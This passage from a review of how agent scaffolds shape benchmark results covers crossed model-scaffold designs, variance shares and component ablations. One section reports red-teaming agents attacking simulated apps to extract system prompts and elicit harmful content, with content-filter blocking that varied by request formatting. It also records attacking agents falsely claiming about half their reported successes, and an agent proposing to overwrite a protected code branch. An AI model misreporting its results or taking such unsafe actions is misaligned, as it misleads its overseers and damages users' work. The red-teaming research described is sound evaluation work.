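The timeout rule mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded whatever patch existed by then. Across the whole study, which included two further models in deepagents, 81 graded runs hit the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch. Opus hit the limit 32 times in deepagents, with 11 passing patches, and only once in Anthropic's scaffold, without a passing patch. An earlier plan counted every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, deepagents' solve rate with Opus would have been about 43% instead of 50%, and Anthropic's scaffold would have been nearly 6 points ahead.

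Whether those 11 runs count as failures depends on what the user needs. The patches were correct, but the agent did not report that it had finished, which matters to a user waiting for that message.

### Similar pass rates with different token counts

Vats and Golev (2026) also found small differences in success in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, an ICML workshop paper. They ran the models Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. Even the largest gap, between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, had an interval from −18 points to zero.

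With Qwen, OpenCode used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. The ratio was similar with MiniMax. Vats and Golev gave the scaffolds the same tasks, time limit and model host, and largely the same system prompt, but each scaffold kept its own tools and retry logic. Goose and OpenHands-SDK stopped after 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit. The turn limits don't explain the gap in token use, because most OpenCode runs ended before 40 turns and OpenCode averaged only slightly more turns than Goose.

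Part of the 40-fold gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Vats and Golev used the totals that each scaffold reported, and Goose's total had no breakdown. Based on the published averages, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. Goose's figure is roughly a page of text, which seems too little for an agent that has to resend its instructions and history each turn, so its total may leave out some of the repeated text.

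Arjmandi's first cost figures had a related mistake. The study's software counted cached text, which a provider stores to avoid processing it again, twice for deepagents but only once for the vendors' scaffolds. Arjmandi withdrew those figures. After the correction, deepagents cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as the vendors' scaffolds with Opus, and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5. Both studies support the view that scaffolds with similar success rates can differ in cost, but Arjmandi's ratios are the better guide to how much.

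How agents failed also varied with the scaffold. OpenHands-SDK submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 6 failed runs with Qwen and 8 with MiniMax, while the other two scaffolds had no such failures. Because the pattern appeared with both models, Vats and Golev attribute it to the scaffold. The evidence is weaker for their claim that OpenCode tends to run out of time. Timeouts accounted for 5 of its failures with Qwen and 10 with MiniMax, but another 15 and 16 fell under faulty reasoning, the category they treat as typical of Goose.

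Although the gaps in these studies are small, changing the scaffold can still hurt a model's performance. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested four models on 58 series of coding requests and compared three fuller scaffolds with a minimal one, mini-swe-agent. None of the fuller scaffolds improved any model's pass rate. GPT-5.6 did equally well in OpenHands and mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3-Flash dropped by 29.3 points in Codex. The paper attributes this drop to the model, because GLM broke previously protected tests more often in all three fuller scaffolds. But GLM broke far fewer in mini-swe-agent, so the drop seems to come from an interaction between model and scaffold, which can only be measured with a crossed design.

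### Attacking agents in two scaffolds

Lasso Security swapped the scaffold on agents that carry out attacks. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security*, Lasso ran five models in both deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK. The agents attacked simulated applications in 20 missions, such as extracting confidential information. Each agent attempted every mission five times, for a total of 1,000 runs. All the models ran on Microsoft's Azure and connected through the same gateway, and the agents had instructions to use only one tool.

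In *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, Underhill (2026) reports that the averages for the two scaffolds were almost identical. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded about equally often in both. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also had similar totals, but it was better at extracting system prompts in one scaffold and at eliciting harmful content in the other.

Kimi K2.6 was the exception, with 22 successes in deepagents and only 1 in the Claude Agent SDK. If the scaffold made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about six times in a million. Lasso traced the failure to protocol translation. The Claude Agent SDK uses Anthropic's format, so Kimi's requests and replies passed through a translation layer, and its attacks ended after an average of 1.0 turn instead of 14.3. An evaluator who tested Kimi only in the Claude Agent SDK would have badly underestimated it as an attacker.

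The translation layer changed along with the scaffold, so Kimi's result doesn't show that the Claude Agent SDK is a poor scaffold for attacks. Translation doesn't always break an agent. DeepSeek's model isn't built for Anthropic's format either, yet it used all 20 of its allowed turns in both scaffolds. Lasso would need to repair the translation for Kimi and rerun the comparison to isolate the scaffold's effect.

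On four missions, Azure's content filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents but none from the Claude Agent SDK. Lasso attributes this to the way the scaffolds format their requests. A count of successful attacks would therefore reflect both the agent's ability and the filter's response to formatting.

Lasso avoided another error by not relying on the attacking agents' own reports. The agents claimed 303 successes, but 155 of those claims were false, and they missed 30 real successes. Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, recommends planting a secret in the target and checking for an exact match. Where that isn't possible, the judge should not know which scaffold produced the run.

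Underhill also reports many cases in which an attack succeeded in one scaffold and failed entirely in the other. This sounds like strong evidence that scaffolds matter, but five runs per side leave a great deal to chance. Call it a flip when a model succeeds at a mission at least once in one scaffold and never in the other, and suppose every attack has a 20% chance of success in either scaffold. The probability of five failures in a row is $0.8^5$, or about 33%, so the probability of a flip is

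$$2 \times 0.8^5 \times (1 - 0.8^5) \approx 0.44$$

Chance alone would produce about 44 flips among Lasso's 100 model-mission pairs. A pair with exactly one success in its ten runs always counts as a flip.

The missions probably weren't all equally difficult, and differences in difficulty lower the number of flips expected by chance. If half the pairings had a 10% success rate and half had 30%, chance would produce about 38 flips. If half were impossible and the rest had a 40% success rate, it would produce about 7. Kimi's results make it likely that some of Lasso's flips were not due to chance, but the count alone can't show how many. Lasso could measure how many flips chance produces by running the same scaffold twice on every mission and counting the flips between the two rounds.

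## Crossing several models with several scaffolds

A crossed design runs every chosen model in every chosen scaffold on the same tasks. The results form a grid with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold. Unlike a single swap, this can show whether the same change would help or hurt other combinations of model and scaffold.

### A two-by-two example

Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, set 300 workplace tasks, such as cleaning sales data. They crossed ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 of the tasks, and seven of the models with the same scaffolds on the other 26, which involve more than text. Programs check the finished files and give partial credit for each completed part, but a run that breaks a safety rule scores zero. Two models and two scaffolds from the 274-task grid are enough to show the method:

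| | OpenCode | Goose | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.5 | 71.25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.1 | 25.9 | 45.5 |
| Scaffold mean | 68.05 | 48.7 | 58.4 |

Sol leads Qwen by 5.9 points in OpenCode and by 45.6 points in Goose, so the size of the model effect depends on the scaffold. The scaffold effect also depends on the model. Moving from OpenCode to Goose lowers Qwen's score by 39.2 points and raises Sol's by half a point.

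The interaction residual measures how far a pair departs from what its model and scaffold would lead one to expect. If $y_{mh}$ is the score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$, $\bar y_{m\cdot}$ the model's mean, $\bar y_{\cdot h}$ the scaffold's mean and $\bar y_{\cdot\cdot}$ the grand mean, the residual is

$$I_{mh} = y_{mh} - \bar y_{m\cdot} - \bar y_{\cdot h} + \bar y_{\cdot\cdot}$$

For Qwen in Goose this is $25.9 - 45.5 - 48.7 + 58.4 = -9.9$. Qwen is the weaker model and Goose the weaker scaffold, so a low score of about 35.8 was likely, but the actual score of 25.9 was 9.9 points lower.

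Residuals are easy to misread because they must sum to zero along every row and column, so all four residuals in a two-by-two grid have the same size. Sol in Goose gets a residual of +9.9 only because Qwen did so badly in Goose. Sol did about equally well in both scaffolds.

### Dividing up the variance

A larger grid has too many residuals to read one by one, so researchers usually summarise it by splitting the variance of the scores. With $r$ numbering the repeated runs, each score is a sum of five parts:

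$$y_{mhr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mhr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's mean lies above or below it, $\beta_h$ is the same for the scaffold, $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction, and $\varepsilon_{mhr}$ is how far one run differs from the average for its pair. If every pair has the same number of runs, the cross terms cancel and the sums of squares add up exactly:

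$$SS_{\text{total}} = SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{scaffold}} + SS_{\text{interaction}} + SS_{\text{runs}}$$

In the two-by-two example, the model effects are ±12.9 points, the scaffold effects ±9.7 and the interactions ±9.9. The model accounts for 46% of the sum of their squares, the scaffold for 26% and the interaction for 28%. Yao and colleagues ran each task only once per model-scaffold pair, so the interaction share also includes any variation due to chance.

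Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, so they could separate the interaction between model and scaffold from differences between runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. When the agent had to find facts in a long patient history, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40%, so a single run per pair would have revealed little about either the model or the scaffold.

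Shares of variance describe how scores differ among the models and scaffolds chosen for the test, so they can't be read as shares of blame. A flaw that every scaffold has, such as the mail assistant's open send tool, would add nothing to the scaffold's share. The environment's contribution doesn't appear either, because the environment is the same for every pair. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes reporting that contribution separately, since outside resources such as the proof checker Lean may explain part of an agent's success on unsolved mathematical problems.

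### What went wrong with Qwen in Goose

In the full grid of ten models and seven scaffolds, the residual for Qwen in Goose is about −24 points. Yao and colleagues checked the traces for the reason. Goose offers a general command line and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 inspected runs, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times, and 68 of those calls were for a file-reading tool. Qwen made no such calls in OpenCode, which has a file-reading tool. Other models in Goose read files through the command line.

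This fault comes from the combination of Qwen and Goose, since Goose's tools are adequate for the other models and Qwen works well with OpenCode's. But the missing tool can't explain most of the 39-point gap. The bad calls occurred on only 33 tasks, and even if all 33 had scored zero for that reason, they would account for roughly 8 points. The traces also show a second pattern, in which Qwen recovers from the bad call and works out the right decisions, but never writes a plan or carries them out. In one task it queried the database it needed but left six required files missing. It is less clear why this happens more in Goose.

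The residuals in the full grid, like those in the two-by-two, depend on which models are included. GLM-5.3-Flash has a residual of +4.6 in Goose, but leaving out Qwen reduces it to +1.9. Qwen's poor result had pulled down Goose's mean, which made GLM's ordinary result look like an especially good match with the scaffold.

Higher-scoring models varied less from one scaffold to another. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between a model's mean score and the standard deviation of its seven scaffold scores was −0.76. Sol's standard deviation was 1.9 points and Qwen's was 14.6. Without Qwen, the lowest-scoring model, the correlation is −0.67. Without Qwen and Gemma-4-31B, the next lowest, it is −0.52, which chance could easily produce among eight models.

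The pattern also disappeared when Yao and colleagues counted only runs that completed every part of a task. The corresponding correlation was then +0.16. Sol's rate of complete success still varied by 9 points across scaffolds, and GLM-5.3's by 13.5. A strong model seems to get most of the work done in any of these scaffolds, but whether it finishes everything depends on the scaffold. Picking a scaffold for each model instead of using one for all models raised the rate of complete success on held-out tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14.

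### Rankings that reverse

Interactions matter most when they change which model or scaffold comes out ahead. Zhang and colleagues, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, analysed 52,168 runs in October 2026. Most came from crossing up to four models with four scaffolds on six benchmarks, with four runs per task. Two of the benchmarks show how unstable the rankings can be:

| Mean score | OpenCode | Codex |
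|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, difficult code repairs | 32.2 | 36.1 |
| MiniMax M3, difficult code repairs | 62.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, long-context planning | 31.0 | 50.7 |
| MiniMax M3, long-context planning | 21.0 | 87.0 |

On the code repairs, MiniMax is far ahead of DeepSeek in OpenCode and slightly behind it in Codex. The gap in Codex is only 5.5 points on 45 tasks, which could be chance, but the interaction between model and scaffold is large, because switching from Codex to OpenCode doubles MiniMax's score and slightly lowers DeepSeek's. On long-context planning, DeepSeek leads in OpenCode and MiniMax leads in Codex. MiniMax also does much better in Codex than in OpenCode on this work, so the claim that it works best in OpenCode holds only for the code repairs.

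Task success and valid completion, the study's measure of clean runs, often favoured different scaffolds. The pairing that finished every office-work run cleanly and still scored about 12 out of 100 was Kimi K2.7 in Codex, and Kimi did no better in Pi. In DeepAgents it completed only 53% of its runs validly but scored 59. An integrator who chose a scaffold by how rarely it crashed would have picked one of the two worst. DeepSeek had the opposite profile from a fragile model, with valid completion between 91% and 94% in all four scaffolds, but its planning scores still ranged from 21 to 51. (A separate audit of Kimi's traces looked for actions that the model intended but never issued.)

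The researchers also calculated interaction residuals for valid completion, and some changed sign between benchmarks. Kimi in Codex was 17.6 points below expectation on the code repairs and 14.4 points above it on long-context planning. Its average residual over all six benchmarks was +0.1 because large positive and negative effects cancelled, so the average alone would obscure the interaction between Kimi and Codex.

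OpenCode had the best overall record across models, and it stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark and recalculated the ranking. The order of the middle two scaffolds, Pi and Codex, depended on which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a May 2026 position paper by a different group, Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that the choice of scaffold often explains more of the variation in scores than the choice of model in comparisons of similarly able models on long tasks. As a result, they say, leaderboards credit models with gains that came from scaffolds.

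Part of their argument is theoretical. Because the scaffold builds the model's context, it determines whether an agent notices an error, how quickly it can correct it and whether it still has the relevant facts fifty steps later. A better model makes fewer errors, but on this view it cannot make up for a scaffold that never reports them.

They also cite public results. On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models were within 4.9 points of one another in the same scaffold, and moving Claude Opus 4.5 from that scaffold to Claude Code raised its score by 9.5. Public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so the group ran its own crossed experiment on 100 coding tasks, with two runs per task:

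| Percentage solved | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The minimal scaffold appends every step to the context, doesn't retry failed tool calls and doesn't check the final patch. The improved one summarises old steps, retrieves relevant ones and retries failed tool calls. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and the ability to return to an earlier state.

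The group calculated the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds and the variance of each scaffold's scores across models. The first averaged 18.48 squared percentage points and the second 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, whereas changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by at most 5.

The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of that ratio. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with nearly identical scores on a coding leaderboard, between 44.6 and 45.4. They picked scaffolds that differed, and deliberately made one of them minimal. Under those conditions, the scaffold variance will usually be larger than the model variance. Leaving out the minimal scaffold reduces the ratio to about 3.3, so the scaffold variance is still larger.

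The results are also subject to chance. If two models get different results on a fifth of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, which is wider than every gap between models in the grid. A second run of the same tasks narrows the margin only a little. This is no reason to think the 7.8 is too high, because noise adds about equally to both variances and tends to pull their ratio towards 1. But the ratio is unstable because the model variance is so small, and the two runs taken separately gave 8.7 and 6.8. The margin matters more for the group's finding that the ranking of two models reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons. Three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

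Zhang, Xu and colleagues do not claim that 7.8 applies universally. They exclude short tasks and comparisons in which one model is far stronger, and they say a crossed experiment on similar models could prove them wrong. They also concede that "similar" has no sound definition, because the leaderboard scores used to judge it depend on scaffolds, and that the field has no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are.

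Their replies to objections vary in strength. They answer the suggestion that better models will make scaffolds unimportant by noting that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code, rather than removing them, as its models improved. This shows that scaffolds still matter, but not that they matter as much as before. Their reply to those who would test every model in one standard scaffold is that any standard suits some models better than others, and the Shanghai reversals support this. They also consider the objection that separating the model from the scaffold is artificial because customers use whole agents. They accept this for someone choosing a product, but point out that reading a leaderboard as a ranking of models means drawing a conclusion about the models themselves.

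The larger Harness-Bench grid allows a fairer test of how much depends on the selection. Its published scores on the 274 tasks give these results for different subsets:

| Included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and chance | Scaffold variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 models, all 7 scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% | 0.55 |
| Without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% | 0.32 |
| Without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% | 0.96 |
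| Also without Nanobot, the weakest scaffold | 45% | 4% | 51% | 0.58 |

The last column uses the same ratio as the position paper. With all ten models, the model matters more than the scaffold. Among the eight strongest, whose mean scores are within 5 points of one another, the two matter about equally. This supports the weaker half of the claim, that the scaffold's influence is often comparable to the model's when the models are similar. However, most of the scaffold's average effect comes from one weak scaffold, Nanobot. Without it, very little of that effect remains, and about half the variance comes from how particular models and scaffolds fit together, or from chance.

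The ratio also has a built-in oddity. For one model, the variance across scaffolds contains both the scaffold effects and that model's interactions. The variance across models in one scaffold contains interactions too. Wang and colleagues proved that the interaction adds the same amount to both averages:

$$\overline{HV} = \frac{SS_{\text{scaffold}} + SS_{\text{interaction}}}{N}, \qquad \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_{\text{model}} + SS_{\text{interaction}}}{N}$$

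Here $\overline{HV}$ is the average variance across scaffolds, $\overline{MV}$ is the average variance across models, and $N$ is the number of scores. The ratio is above 1 only if the scaffold's average effect is larger than the model's. A strong interaction brings the ratio closer to 1, whether it would otherwise be above or below 1, so a value near 1 can mean that neither the model nor the scaffold has much effect on its own. In the position paper's grid, the interaction was small, and the scaffold alone accounted for about 88% of the variance.

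Other experiments are consistent with this. In the medical study, the ratio was between 0.18 and 0.64 on every kind of task when all five models were included, but reached 1.45 on long patient histories when only three were. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times that of the scaffold effects. Their models ran from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, a far wider spread of ability than the position paper allows. Their design was also only partly crossed, because each company's own scaffold ran only that company's models. By contrast, in *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold around the model HY4 raised its score by 11.0 points, while two changes of model within a fixed scaffold made differences of 5.1 and 6.0 points.

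Whether the model or the scaffold matters more therefore depends on the alternatives available. A company choosing among three leading models for a hastily built scaffold will probably gain more from improving the scaffold, while a company running a small model in a mature scaffold may gain more from a better model.

### Separate abilities for models and scaffolds

Full grids are expensive, and public leaderboards already hold thousands of results from incomplete ones. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams, offers a way to use them. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the difference. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split an agent's ability in two. The probability that model $m$ in scaffold $s$ solves task $j$ is

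$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ the scaffold's and $\beta_j$ the task's difficulty. Because the abilities are separate, the equation can predict how a model will do in a scaffold it has never run in, provided that each has results with other partners.

The curve $\sigma$ also changes what counts as an interaction. A scaffold that adds 1 to ability raises a 50% chance of success to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. On a percentage scale, the scaffold seems to help the weaker agent more, but in the equation it helps both equally. This effect can't explain why stronger models varied less in Harness-Bench, because most scores there were close to 70, and the curve's steepness barely changes around there.

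Ge and colleagues assume that the model's ability and the scaffold's ability add. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested this by including a third term for each pairing of model and scaffold. Using 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Bulut first estimated that the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, their separate contributions cannot be calculated from the results, so the split between them depends on the statistical assumptions.

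Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the part of the leaderboard where models and scaffolds really do cross. This left 35 runs, and the shares changed considerably:

| Share of variance in ability | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, crossed part | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

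With so few runs, the scaffold's 14% could plausibly be anything from 2% to 39%. The Terminal-Bench result is more reliable because that leaderboard has many more models in several scaffolds, and its rules call for five attempts at every task.

The pair term was small, but leaving it out made the fit clearly worse on both benchmarks, so model and scaffold abilities do not strictly add. With one company's scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53%, its best result, while GPT-4o scored 26%, one of its worst. Some of the pair term isn't true interaction, because different versions of a scaffold can share a name and runs differ by chance. Bad data can also inflate the term. Two runs had result files that did not match their reported scores, and including them would have increased the pair variance more than fivefold.

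Zhang, Xu and colleagues had written that results like these, in which scaffolds vary much less than models, would be in tension with their thesis. The tension is weaker than it looks because the SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and three years of progress in models will outweigh almost any difference between scaffolds. The agents in those runs solved anywhere from 0.4% to 79% of the tasks. Scaffolds matter more when the comparison includes only the strongest agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which uses the same leaderboard, found that a single model's score could differ by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds, more than the spread among the top thirty entries.

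These estimates are also not causal. Teams submit their own agents and choose the model and scaffold together, so a scaffold may seem strong because skilled engineers used it and spent more on each run. The estimates predict scores well, but knowing the scaffold adds little accuracy. For SWE-bench pairs that had not run together before, Bulut's equation missed the true score by 7.4 points on average, while using the model's average score in other scaffolds missed by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the equation did slightly better, with an error of 4.1 points compared with 4.9 for the model's average.

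## Removing or replacing prompts, tools, memory and control flow

Two scaffolds can differ in their prompts, tools, memory and control flow all at once, so an integrator can't tell what to fix just from seeing that an agent fails less often in one of them. An ablation changes one of these components and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged. As Jarmak points out, the comparison isolates that component only if the model, tasks, token budget and scoring also stay the same.

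The simplest ablation deletes the component. The integrator can also replace what the component supplies, for example by giving the agent facts known to be correct instead of what its memory would have returned.

| Component | Deletion or reduction | Replacement | Result that implicates the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Cut it to a bare statement of the task | The same instructions in different words | Failures fall without the instructions, or change with the wording |
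| Tools | Remove a tool or shorten its description | A recorded correct result | Failures fall when the tool is gone or its result is correct |
| Memory | Start each run with an empty memory | Only the facts the task needs, checked in advance | Failures fall when the facts are correct |
| Control flow | Use a bare loop with no planning or checking | A fixed plan or a different stopping rule | Failures fall under the new plan or rule |

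### Supplying a correct input

Suppose the mail assistant keeps writing to customers who asked not to be contacted, and the integrator suspects its memory. Emptying the memory will probably make the failures more frequent. That would show that the memory was useful, but the original failures could still have come from either the memory or the model. Putting the correct do-not-contact list in the context is a more informative test. If the failures stop, the memory had lost or garbled the list. If they continue, the model had the list and didn't use it, so the evidence points to the model.

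*MemTrace* (2026) tested long-term memory systems on 80 questions. The systems solved 16.9% on average, while the model solved 82.5% when it received the relevant evidence directly. With the evidence, it also solved 85% of 40 questions that all 13 systems had failed. Most of these failures therefore came from the memory systems. The questions the model still failed need another explanation, such as a reasoning error.

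An investigator can supply correct inputs one after another until the failures stop. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, first gave the agent the correct memories. This nearly eliminated errors on questions about the memories themselves, but many errors remained on tasks that required the agent to use tools or produce a piece of work. Also supplying the right tools, their order and the source of each argument removed a large part of the remaining errors, which had arisen when the agent had to turn the facts in memory into actions.

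A model may struggle to use information even when it is in the context. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on facts that had changed over time. The model answered 37 of 100 questions correctly when given the whole history, about 7,000 tokens, and 97 when given only the relevant statements. It was evidently poor at picking out the current fact, but a scaffold could have compensated by selecting the facts for it. The two conditions also used different prompts, so selection may not account for the whole difference. The 97% is best treated as a ceiling because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the statements, which no memory system could do in real use.

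Irrelevant material lowered accuracy less in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), from 93.3% with only the relevant evidence to 88.8% with the full history. Six memory systems scored between 41.5% and 88.4%. If a model fails when given the full history, an investigator should therefore retest it with only the relevant evidence before attributing the failure to the model.

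Researchers can also keep the scaffold and replace the model, as Joshi did with a script of prepared replies. The script can, for example, cut a reply off midway, or request two tools and have the second finish first. No model takes part, so any mishandling is the scaffold's fault. In one case the connection closed before the reply had properly ended, and the scaffold displayed and stored the fragment as a complete answer. An engineer reading an ordinary trace could easily have concluded that the model had stopped too early.

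### System prompts

Cutting the system prompt to a bare statement of the task tests whether any of its instructions hurt performance. If the agent then fails less often, the integrator can restore the instructions one at a time to find which ones cause the failures. This can uncover instructions like Claude Code's 25-word limit, which lowered scores by 3%.

Rewording the prompt tests whether the result depends on exact phrasing. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) built agents from five blocks of prompt text (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) and wrote three versions of each block with the same meaning. An agent with only the tool block beat an agent with all five in every version, by 3%, 20% and 13%. But the ranking of the six tested combinations changed greatly between versions, with rank correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. A small difference between two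 prompts may therefore reflect the wording more than the component the text describes.

Adding good instructions doesn't always help either. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the tools, skills and memory of several agents while keeping each scaffold's own loop. Giving agents a library of skills, which are written procedures they can open when needed, raised accuracy in only 2 of 16 comparisons. Kimi K2.6, running in the scaffold ZeroClaw, opened the maths procedure on every attempt at a set of graduate-level science questions, and its accuracy fell. Without the record of which files the agent opened, one might have guessed that it ignored the procedure.

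### Tools

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with a fixed loop and varied its planning, tools and context management. They ran four models on two coding benchmarks, for a total of 176 settings. In one ablation they removed the specialised tools for reading, searching and editing files, which left a general command line. In another they removed planning. These are the results on the 500 software repairs of SWE-bench Verified:

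| Percentage solved | Full scaffold | Command line only | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.6 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 69.0 |

Four of the eight changes are statistically significant, namely both changes for Nemotron 30B and the command-line results for Nemotron 550B and Mistral. Removing the specialised tools hurt the smallest model and helped the largest Nemotron, whose cost per task also fell by more than half. It hurt Mistral on these repairs. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on the command line anyway, Mistral's score rose from 37.1% to 43.8%, though this could be chance. The specialised tools therefore prevent failures only for some models on some tasks.

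Much of the decline in the smallest model, Nemotron 30B, can be traced to calls to tools that no longer existed. Qwen made similar calls in Goose. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of Nemotron's command-line runs ended after such calls. The ablation removed tools the model had learned to call, so it measured both how useful the tools were and how well the model adapted to losing them.

An average can also combine gains on some problems with losses on others. Zhou and colleagues removed the tool descriptions and related instructions from Kimi in OpenCode, then gave it 30 competition maths problems, four times each. Correct attempts rose from 104 to 116 out of 120. With the tools, the agent had solved every problem at least once, but without them it solved 29 on all four attempts and failed the other one every time. Removing the tools made the agent more consistent on most problems but may have left it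 unable to solve one. Four failures are weak evidence for that, since an agent with a 25% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would fail four times in a row about a third of the time.

Integrators can also keep a tool and simplify its description. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, cut each description to a name, the arguments and one clause. In the same setting, the tools returned unprocessed results, so the change in performance can't be attributed to the descriptions alone. The position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues cites a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. The gain could have come from having fewer tools to choose from or from a shorter prompt.

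If the integrator suspects that a tool returns bad results, the best test is to replace its output with a correct result recorded earlier. Suppose the mail assistant's calendar tool sometimes reports the wrong time zone. If the assistant still books the wrong hour when it receives the correct time, repairing the tool won't be enough. The recorded result must match the assistant's request, because a reply for a different day would introduce a new fault.

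### Memory

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) changed a single memory record and held everything else fixed. Its 150 test cases involve coding agents that rely on stored facts about a project. In one example, a false record lists a protected branch of the code as unprotected, and the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. When the record was false rather than correct, the share of cases in which the agent (running GPT-5.6 Sol) acted correctly and safely fell from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the share with an unsafe action rose from zero to 42.7%.

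Deleting the false record reduced the harm but did not restore the success rate. Deletion removes the misinformation but also a fact the agent needs. Replacing the false record with the correct one gives a better estimate of how many failures the false one caused, and shows that the agent fails in 19.3% of cases for other reasons.

Peng and colleagues' repair system raised the result with false records to 93.3%, higher than the plain agent's result with correct records. The system checks the agent's revised actions as well as its memory, so the improvement can't all be due to the corrected record. An integrator who attributed the whole gain of about 55 points to fixing bad memory would overestimate the damage that bad memory did.

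Memory can help one scaffold and hurt another even with the same model. Zhou and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B keep notes between maths problems under three different retention rules. Accuracy rose in OpenCode and fell in OpenClaw and ZeroClaw under all three. OpenCode puts earlier solutions directly in the prompt, while the other two scaffolds search a store of summaries. The comparison doesn't isolate that difference, and turning memory on also added an instruction to use it. Without a scaffold or tools, the model scored 89.2%, higher than any of the nine combinations of scaffold and retention rule.

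A memory can't help with a task if it holds nothing relevant, so Jarmak recommends restricting the main comparison to tasks where the memory could have returned something useful. Agents may also not use a component at all. Fan and colleagues tested a tool that let agents recover old results the scaffold had cut from the context. Adding the tool improved success in 15 comparisons, reduced it in 14 and made no difference in 3. In more than half of the settings that offered the tool, no agent ever called it. The cut results might still have been useful if the scaffold had restored them automatically.

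Managing the context helped much more when the token limit was low. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, agents that shortened their history solved 35.7 percentage points more of the software repair tasks than agents that did not. With 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 2.7 points. Without shortening, 78.7% of runs overflowed at the lower limit and 8.7% at the higher one, so the main benefit of shortening was that it let runs continue.

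Counting the specific error that a component should prevent can link an ablation's effect to that component. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), an agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash attempted 241 simulated science tasks. With its stored observations hidden, the agent repeatedly looked up things it already knew in 48 tasks, up from 14. The researchers had defined this error before running the ablation. The agent ran only once without its memory, but a rise in the expected error is more convincing than a fall in the overall score would be.

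### Control flow

Comparing a bare loop with the full scaffold shows whether the planning, checks and retries help. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, removing planning nearly halved Nemotron 30B's success rate on software repairs but had no clear effect on the other models' rates. For the two strongest models, planning mostly saved money. Mistral cost $3.14 per task with planning and $4.65 without it.

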